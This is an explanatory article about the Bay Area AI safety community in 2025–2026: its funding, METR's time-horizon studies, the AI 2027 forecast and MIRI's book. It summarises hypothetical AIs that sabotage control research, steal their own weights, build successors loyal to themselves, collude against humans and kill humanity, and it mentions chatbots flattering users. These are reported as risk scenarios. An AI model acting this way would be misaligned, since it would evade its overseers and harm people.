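# The Berkeley and San Francisco AI safety community in 2025

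## Where the community worked in 2025, and who paid for it

The AI safety community of the San Francisco Bay Area is a network of researchers, forecasters, writers and activists who expect advanced artificial intelligence to be dangerous and work in different ways to make it less so. AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, including harm from AI that acts against its makers' intentions. Many in the network worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For years its members mainly did research and argued online. In 2025 parts of the network turned to the public and to politics, with a forecast, a book, protests and preparations for election spending. The people behind these efforts often disagreed, but many of them spent time in the same few buildings.

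Most of the people came from two older movements, rationalism and effective altruism. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, an online forum that opened in 2009 for essays on clear thinking and soon filled with arguments about AI. The forum declined after a few years, and in 2017 the team that is now Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit, revived it. Effective altruism, which tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, overlaps with the rationalist community and has been a main source of AI safety money and staff.

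The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), METR and FAR Labs are in Berkeley, while OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the start-ups are across the bay in San Francisco. MIRI, which the LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to start, spent years on the theory of controlling a superintelligence and now argues that nobody should build one. METR tests what AI models can do. FAR Labs is a shared office run by the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

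Austin Chen, who runs the charitable funding platform Manifund, asked the heads of the Berkeley hubs why they were not in San Francisco, where the AI companies were. None had a good answer, and all hoped somebody else would open a place in the city. One reader of Chen's account suggested that San Francisco had lacked a successful first project for others to gather around. That fits the history, since MIRI and the LessWrong team were already in Berkeley when the shared offices opened there.

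### Constellation

The research centre Constellation began as a sideline of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical work on AI safety. In an early recruitment post, Redwood Research described it as an office where organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future could share what they knew. Staff of MIRI, the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker in effective altruism, often worked there. Constellation has since become an independent nonprofit. In a 2025 job advertisement, *Programs Team Manager*, it reported that over 100 people from dozens of organisations regularly used the centre each week. On later pages, it reported more than 300 weekly visitors, which may include people making short visits.

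Much of Constellation's work is training. Its *Astra Fellowship* took applications in August and September 2025 for a five-month programme starting in January. Fellows receive $8,400 a month, and those doing experiments get about $15,000 a month more for computing, so a fellow who does experiments costs about $117,000 over the five months, not counting desks and meals. *Visiting Fellow*, a notice for established researchers, offered housing, travel and weekday meals for three to six months. An incubator gives founders of new organisations four months of funding. Constellation also holds weekly seminars, and in November 2025 it ran a day of technical talks for people from industry.

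Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first fellows now work full-time in AI safety. The figure is hard to interpret because the programme selects people who already want such jobs. Astra's influence on the *AI 2027* forecast is clearer. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, and the scenario they began there became the published forecast.

The mentor list also shows the centre's close ties to funders and companies. Thirteen of the 34 mentors in strategy and governance came from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). Mentors from OpenAI and Anthropic took part through their employers' safety fellowships, which Constellation helps run.

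### Lighthaven and its calendar

Lighthaven is a campus of about 30,000 square feet that Lightcone converted from a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, described the campus's history in a 2024 appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Lightcone paid $16.5 million for the property and about $6 million to renovate it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to AI safety, provided the mortgage, on which Lightcone owes about $1 million in interest a year. Habryka filled the buildings and gardens with small nooks because he believes that the best conversations have two to six people and that conference hallways produce crowds of twenty.

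The venue had its busiest year in 2025, though Lightcone organised only two of the events. LessOnline, its annual gathering for bloggers and their readers, drew over 600 people and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. For Inkhaven, 41 writers lived on campus in November and published a post every day. They paid $2,000 to $4,000 each, about half of them with financial help, and sponsors added about $75,000. Lightcone estimates it lost around $50,000 on Inkhaven, mostly in rent it could have charged other users of the space. The residents wrote 212 of the 748 posts published on LessWrong that month.

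Tenants ran nearly everything else on Lighthaven's calendar. Manifund ran Manifest, a conference about prediction markets. The Curve brought together people who disagree about the future of AI; its founder, Rachel Weinberg, has since joined Constellation's staff. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, paid the most. It booked space for five months of 2025 for about $1.2 million, more than a third of what the venue earned. MATS then moved its summer programme to its own building, so Lighthaven needed other bookings for summer 2026.

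### What Lightcone spent, and why its funders left

Lightcone publishes its finances in detail, so its books give the best view of what such a place costs.

| Lightcone in 2025 | Spent | Earned | Donors had to cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighthaven, including $1M of mortgage interest for 2025 | $3.6M | $3.2M | $0.4M |
| LessWrong and other projects, net | | | $1.7M |
| Mortgage interest deferred from 2024 | $1.0M | | $1.0M |
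| Total | | | $3.1M |

Habryka had forecast in 2024 that Lighthaven would break even in 2025 on $2.6 million of revenue. Revenue was $0.6 million higher than forecast, but costs were $1 million higher. The costs included about $300,000 in property tax, which Lightcone may get back if it is granted an exemption. With that refund, the venue would have come close to paying for itself. The lasting expense is LessWrong, which is free and carries no advertisements. Habryka estimated that advertisements would bring in about $40,000 a year. With the deferred interest settled, Lightcone expected to need about $2 million in donations for 2026.

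Three institutions used to provide most of that money. One of them, the FTX Future Fund, closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and the exchange's bankruptcy estate then tried to recover the fund's grants. Lightcone returned about half of what it had received and spent another 15% on lawyers.

Open Philanthropy stopped funding Lightcone because Good Ventures, which provides most of its money, decided to accept no more recommendations to fund Lightcone or almost anything else that involves building up the rationalist community. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Habryka attributes the decision to the risk to Moskovitz's reputation and says that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. But Eli Rose, who had handled some of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote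 that Good Ventures withdrew before his team had decided whether to continue, and that he did not know what the team would have decided.

That left the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives away much of his money. Panels of outside recommenders advise the fund, but about half of the recommenders usually have to recuse themselves on Lightcone because they are friends with its staff. Tallinn and an associated charity had also put up $1.7 million for the settlement with the FTX estate as an advance on later gifts, so Tallinn pays out only half of what the fund recommends for Lightcone until the withheld money reaches $1.29 million. By Habryka's rough estimate, all this left about a sixth of the institutional funding of 2022.

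So Lightcone turned to individual donors. In December 2025 Habryka asked for $2 million to carry on as before, hoped for $3 million, and warned that with less than $1.4 million he would expect to close and sell the campus. Donations through the website Every.org alone had passed that minimum by March 2026, at $1,404,191, and reached $1,457,155 by June, still short of $2 million. Lightcone also received gifts by other routes, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching donations at a rate of 12.5% until the end of March.

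MIRI's fundraiser went similarly that winter. It had a target of $6 million and raised about $1.8 million from some 350 donors, over two thirds of it on or after Christmas Day, plus a $1.6 million match from the same fund, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Large new donations came only in 2026.

Habryka expected a much bigger source of funding to emerge. He thought Anthropic's employees might try to give away billions of dollars a year if the company's shares became easy to sell. He also said he would not want staff of the leading AI companies to supply more than about 40% of Lightcone's budget, because donors who know one another can stop giving together.

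### Is it worth the money?

Habryka wrote in the 2024 appeal that he knew of no organisation that had been more cost-effective than Lightcone at reducing the risk from AI over the previous five years. He credits Lightcone, which built the *AI 2027* website, with about 30% of that project's impact, while the forecasters' estimates are nearer 15%. For its help with MIRI's book, he credits it with 7% of the book's impact. To value *AI 2027*, he calculated that its ten million page views would have cost $20 million as advertising, at $2 a click, while the project cost roughly $750,000. This calculation measures how many people looked at the forecast, and Habryka concedes that it is far from obvious whether the attention did good. He has also written that the harm done by the wider social circle around Lightcone is probably comparable to the benefits.

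There is better evidence for LessWrong. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people whose work it valued what had helped them into the field, weighted the answers by the importance of each person's work and divided by cost. LessWrong came out at $46 per point of impact, against $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Rose accepted the surveys as good evidence that LessWrong shaped careers, but he added that most people who answer such surveys had a good experience and that the method hardly captures harm. He also thought the benefit of each further dollar probably falls more steeply at LessWrong than at many other grantees, perhaps three to ten times as steeply, a number he called very made-up. He had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects. Even so, he thought many readers who share Lightcone's goals and approach could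 reasonably count it among their best options for a donation.

One donor who had given Lightcone $100,000 declined to give again for 2026. He told Habryka that Lightcone multiplies the efforts of others, and that there were few people whose efforts he wanted multiplied. He would rather see the team do research or build something new.

The most hostile assessment was Mikhail Samin's *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025), which appeared at the start of Inkhaven, while Samin was a guest there. He objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke, and that Habryka was willing to rent the place to AI companies even for recruiting. Some of Samin's friends had donated because they believed they were supporting a refuge from those companies, and they regretted it. Habryka answered that he would charge an AI company perhaps three or four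 times the usual price, so that it would lose more from the deal than it gained. He also said that he does not ban people from a place of debate for being wrong. By Habryka's own account, donors who want a venue that turns AI companies away should give elsewhere.

Samin's other complaint was personal. He had told Habryka about a third party's plans and afterwards asked him not to use the information against that party. Habryka refused, saying the request came too late and went far beyond keeping a secret, though he says he still treated the information as sensitive. They disagree more about a listener's obligations in such a case than about what happened.

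Samin also thought LessWrong could run on much less money. Habryka estimates that even a skeleton crew would need about $300,000 a year, but that is well under what Lightcone spends, so they mainly disagree about how much development and moderation a forum needs. Habryka says forums die without them.

Lighthaven can look absurd to an outsider. *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026), a satirical dispatch for the *Oakland Review of Books*, describes an evening there in September 2026 for people afraid that AI would kill them. Thornton thought the courtyard felt like "a wedding catered very quickly by children". The espresso machine was worth up to $16,000, and the moderator kept addressing the crowd of about seventy as 500 people. When he asked who doubted the danger, Thornton raised a hand and soon ended up in a side room with the other doubters. Thornton took this as a way to get sceptics out of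 the way, though it might equally have been a discussion group. The piece is at least good evidence that Lighthaven was still operating nine months after the appeal.

### Mox, on the other side of the bay

Chen opened Mox, a coworking space on two floors of 1680 Mission Street in San Francisco, on 15 February 2025 with $300,000 from Manifund. He wanted effective altruists and AI safety researchers to share a space with the city's engineers and AI company staff. Six weeks later, Mox had over 40 members, no outside grants and enough money for about two more months. Chen wrote that coworking spaces are bad businesses and named several in the movement that had failed or were failing, including Lightcone's earlier offices.

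Mox survived its first year and grew quickly. *An incubator & community space in SF*, Mox's appeal from early 2026, lists 183 active members, 15 private offices and 377 events. By then Mox occupied four floors. Five residencies had used the building, including a fellowship for video makers that Mox developed itself. Mox was spending about $1.2 million a year, less than the lowest of the three budgets Chen had drawn up. It had received $600,000 from members, tenants and events, and $800,000 in grants. It relied more on philanthropy than Chen had planned, since he had guessed that gifts would cover 20% to 50% of costs. For 2026, Mox projected $1.4 million in revenue and $1.5 million in costs, and asked donors for at least $450,000.

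It is less clear whether Mox brought the two worlds together. Joel Becker, a METR researcher who shares a house with Chen, endorsed the appeal but said Mox did little to bring in staff from the big AI companies, even for drinks. He also thought Constellation would become the main centre in San Francisco if it ever opened there. Chen agreed with both points. He said his team spent much of its time finding ways to pay the bills, such as letting offices to tech start-ups, and that Constellation seemed unlikely to move soon. In late 2026, Constellation remained in Berkeley and Mox was still hosting meetups.

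## Spring 2025: METR's measurements and the AI 2027 forecast

Two groups from this network published work in the spring of 2025 that reached far beyond it. In March, METR introduced a new way of measuring AI models. On 3 April the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, released *AI 2027*, a story in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. The group used METR's measurement to argue for its dates. METR's later studies also bear on the forecast. METR found in July 2025 that AI tools were slowing some programmers down, and in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by more than the forecasters had thought likely.

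### Measuring AI in human working time

Exam scores don't clearly show what work an AI model could do, so METR sorted tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the same paper, describes 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Seven are machine learning research problems of eight hours each, and the longest software tasks take up to 30 hours. Engineers and security specialists with about five years' experience made over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR defined a task's length as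 the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, and estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the decline:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability and zero into one half. METR fits β and h separately for each model. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. h is the 50% time horizon, because when t = h the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half.

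The best model of March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, compared with two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. In the revised text, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A model with a 50-minute horizon could not be relied on to complete 50-minute tasks unsupervised. In its summary for general readers, METR reported that models at the time almost always succeeded at tasks that took people under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that took them more than about four hours. The horizons were four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, though they were improving on these at a similar rate.

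The measured horizons also depend on which humans are timed. On a few jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times. METR argued that errors in the level matter much less than errors in the trend. If every horizon were ten times too long, or 3.3 doublings, the forecast dates would move by only about two years. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, AI would reach month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but the models of 2024 and 2025 alone suggested faster growth, which would bring the date forward by about two and a half years.

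### The scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led *AI 2027*. He had written a similar scenario in 2021 that had held up well. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had done research at MIRI and founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

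Lifland wrote a first version of *AI 2027* in early 2024. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe writing the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapping it and starting again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from over 100 people.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 its coding agents have sped up its algorithmic progress by 50%, and in early 2027 it is close to a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of the best engineers faster and more cheaply. China steals the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, so OpenBrain's lead shrinks to a few months. Each generation of AI does more of the work of building the next. The AIs automate coding first, then all of AI research, and superintelligence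 arrives about a year after the superhuman coder.

By then the AIs have goals of their own and seem to be sabotaging the research meant to control them. An employee leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee decides to continue. The AIs build successors loyal to them, fill the economy with robots, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months moving to a safer design, which happens to work.

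Eli Lifland and his co-authors thought the race ending of AI 2027 was the more likely one. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said they had tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but could not make one seem realistic. MIRI's book, published in autumn 2025, was even more pessimistic.

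The title AI 2027 was easy to misread. At publication, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. The medians were later because superhuman AI could come decades after 2027 but only a little before it. In August 2026, for example, Lifland gave a coding milestone a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030, and a 90% chance only by October 2070. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began but moved later before publication. Lifland said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, so they left it. In November 2025 they added an explanatory note to the website.

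AI 2027 had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, by its authors' count. Lightcone, which built the website, counts about five million users and ten million page views for 2025, slightly more users than LessWrong had. Habryka guesses that around 100 million people read or watched something about the scenario elsewhere. The two most popular videos about it have about nine million and four million views. Lightcone also reports that the US vice president, JD Vance, read the scenario.

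### The curve behind the dates

The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail. But it kept spreading, so in June 2025 titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which is nearly as long as the write-up it criticizes. The critique examines the simulation the team used to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive, especially how the simulation extends METR's trend.

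The problem is easier to see with round numbers, which are illustrative and not the team's settings. If the time horizon is one hour today and doubles every seven months, it reaches a working month (167 hours) after about 7.4 doublings, or 52 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last (7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67), it gets there in about 38 months. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into 70 months, because 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at 70 months, whether it starts at one hour or one second.

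The team gave roughly 40% of the weight to a curve of this kind and about as much to ordinary exponential growth. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, so its curve became infinite after 45 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic, who also worked on METR's paper, thought six weeks would be enough. Those thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but the curve passes them less than a year apart. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

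titotal accepted that such a curve might serve as an approximation over a short period. The complaint was that nobody had given good reasons for this one, or put any uncertainty on the 10%, which is among the most influential numbers in the model. The team had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one day to two, that progress had recently sped up, and that a superhuman AI should have no limit on task length at all. titotal doubted the first because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. The recent speed-up fits many other curves. Another of the team's arguments, that companies now release models sooner after training them, points towards slower growth if it points anywhere, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

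Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared, and a revision of the model that June added uncertainty to the 10%. In reply, he called the model imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and said publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve on it. That is a fair defence of publishing the model, but it does little to justify the curve. A year later the team conceded much of the point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to automating coding, and that disagreements over the curve's shape could lead to vastly different predictions. By then they preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers.

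### Do the tools save programmers time?

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether AI makes programmers more productive. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on mature projects where they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

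The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

This result can be reconciled with METR's time horizons, because the horizons compare AI with skilled people who are new to a task, while these developers knew their code very well. A model that can do an hour of a newcomer's work may save an expert no time. The trial covered few people, and the tools they used were soon out of date, so its most lasting result may be how badly the developers misjudged their own speed.

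METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. It also warned that the data were unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this problem worse. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, and has since tried other methods. One was a survey of 349 technical workers, which asked how much more value they produced with AI, because people take on different work when AI makes it easier.

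By early 2026, the forecasters thought that AI had sped up research in early 2025 by less than they had assumed when they wrote the scenario. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original figure for the start of the scenario. Kokotajlo treats the 4% from the second trial as something like a lower bound. In August 2026, he estimated that AI made engineers at the leading companies twice as fast. Anthropic's staff had put the figure at four times in an internal survey in April 2026.

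Staff may well overestimate their uplift, as the developers in METR's study did. But Kokotajlo wants to know how fast uplift is growing, and their answers still show that if they overestimate by a similar amount each time. In his simple model, uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles every five months. He thinks full coding automation requires 20x uplift. Starting from 2x, the part that AI adds must grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. That takes 21 months, so uplift reaches 20x in May 2028.

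### Later, then sooner

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates. It also switched to a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder. An AI meets this milestone if a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The medians below are for that milestone.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
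| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published the first full check of the scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion, but its valuation lagged. The time horizon is harder to grade because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasting model. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its final year, from coding automation to superintelligence,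 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and staff slows as they expect.

The forecast dates moved earlier within months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* used METR's updated measurements to calculate that horizons had recently been doubling about every three and a half months, or tenfold a year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of four months and Lifland on four and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one. Such a large change based on an impression shows how much the forecast still depends on judgement.

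The measurement was also becoming less precise. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that this made it hard to tell how much better it was than earlier models, or whether the latest acceleration was real. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) later re-analyzed METR's data, by then covering 228 tasks, and found that a different statistical model predicted success better than METR's standard curve. In August, with more results available, Lifland and colleagues estimated that real progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Their three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave similar dates.

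### METR inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

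The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. In Anthropic's version, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. On this evidence alone, a reader could believe in a modest speed-up.

METR had seen much more evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. The redactions include METR's grounds for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration and its analysis of what might slow progress,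 so outsiders have to take METR's word on both. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what doubling the pace of AI progress would require. Progress also comes from more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If computing power for experiments matters as much as researchers' labour, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so the figure by now might be about ten. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve. The two figures are close, but METR's 2025 trial is a reason not to rely on the staff's number.

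METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

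The forecasters published their own response that day, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

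Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running their existing model and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. The model had treated those runs as very unlikely, so February deserves less weight than the other dates. They said they had written quickly and might have made errors, though probably none that would change the conclusion. METR's report influenced them more than anything else, so their confidence depends heavily on evidence the public cannot see.

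In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised mainly that so many people were surprised, since AI company staff had been saying the same thing for months. He also backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. Lifland and his colleagues do not think companies are on track to make a superhuman researcher safe, and they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

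## Autumn 2025: the book and the protests that called for a halt

MIRI had wanted an international agreement for years, and its two best-known figures made the case for one to the general public in a book published in September 2025. Lifland and his colleagues moved closer to MIRI's position when they called for such an agreement in November 2026. A separate group, Stop AI, shared MIRI's fear and sought much the same remedy, a permanent ban. MIRI relied on persuasion, but Stop AI was willing to break the law and chained shut the doors of OpenAI.

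### MIRI turns to the public

Yudkowsky founded MIRI's forerunner in 2000 to build a superintelligence, as Collier recounts in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. He soon concluded that building one would be dangerous, and the institute turned to making it safe by working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend.

By 2022 Yudkowsky had lost hope of solving the alignment problem. On 1 April that year he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spent about 18 months on their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

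Other researchers were making the same move. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was now plenty of research and that the field needed people to explain it. By then he had appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders.

### The book's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth, whoever made it. They do not claim that present AI systems could do this, or say when a dangerous one will arrive. They expect somebody to make a superintelligence unless governments intervene, because companies are trying to, AI can speed up the work, and nothing in physics rules it out. Kraus (2025) sets out the steps in their argument from there to extinction in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and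 security site Lawfare.

The book's argument begins with how engineers make AI models. They train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those numbers and tell what the model will do in a new situation. The book calls such systems "grown, not crafted" and compares the engineers to parents, who can make a baby without understanding its genes.

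Training also produces something like wants. A chess program protects its queen and sets traps because such moves win games, so it behaves as if it wanted to win, whether or not it feels anything. The book predicts the same of any AI trained to succeed at difficult tasks.

But rewarding good behaviour does not determine which goal a model acquires. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and it produced people who crave ice cream. An AI trained to be helpful and honest might likewise acquire a goal that produces helpful behaviour in training but different behaviour once the AI has more options. The book predicts that a superintelligence's goals would be strange, and that keeping humans alive would rarely be the best way to achieve them.

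They then argue that humanity would lose the conflict. A superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody had foreseen. They compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants.

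The book also argues that engineers could not learn from their mistakes, as they usually do, because the first failure with a powerful enough AI would leave nobody to try again. It compares making such an AI safe to launching a space probe that nobody can repair, running a nuclear reactor whose reactions happen faster than its operators can respond, and defending a computer against an intelligent attacker. It concludes that the task is far beyond present knowledge.

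So they want an international treaty to shut down all research and development that could lead to superintelligence and to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips. Nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight fit in a single server, while companies train their leading models on tens of thousands, so the rule would apply to many small laboratories as well as the big companies. Collier attributes such strict rules to the authors' belief that an AI able to improve its own code would not need much hardware.

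### Where the critics disagree

Collier worries about superintelligence too, but she thinks the book leaves out the premise it most depends on, which is fast takeoff. Fast takeoff is the idea that AI will jump abruptly from below human ability to far above it. If AI improves gradually, researchers can study each generation and use what they learn on the next, so they get more than one try. She found only two sentences on fast takeoff in the introduction, and no defence of it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on it.

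He has a point, since even under slow progress some AI will be the first that could defeat humanity, and nobody can safely test it in that position. But the speed of progress determines how much that AI resembles the ones before it. If it resembles them closely, earlier tests are informative, and the authors' near-certainty is hard to justify. Kraus makes the same argument. The authors answer in the book's online supplement that an AI which cannot kill its testers operates "under a different regime" from one that can. Kraus accepts that this might be so, but sees no good reason to expect such a sharp difference.

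Collier also doubts that the argument depends much on how engineers train AI. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. She points out that today's models learn from human writing and that they have failed for familiar reasons. Chatbots flatter users, for example, because flattery keeps people using the product. Companies have also made openly hostile chatbots very rare. She agrees that these fixes may not work on much more capable systems, but objects that the book cites the failures without mentioning the fixes.

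Kraus adds that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can stop training, test a model and change course. He thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could do alignment research. The authors reply that an AI good enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus accepts that this is difficult but thinks AI might be useful before it reaches that point.

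He is also unsure that a hostile AI would win, because people could make each obstacle that Sable overcomes harder, with better security at laboratories or with other AI systems checking its messages. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans could not control those other systems either, and that the AIs might cooperate against humans.

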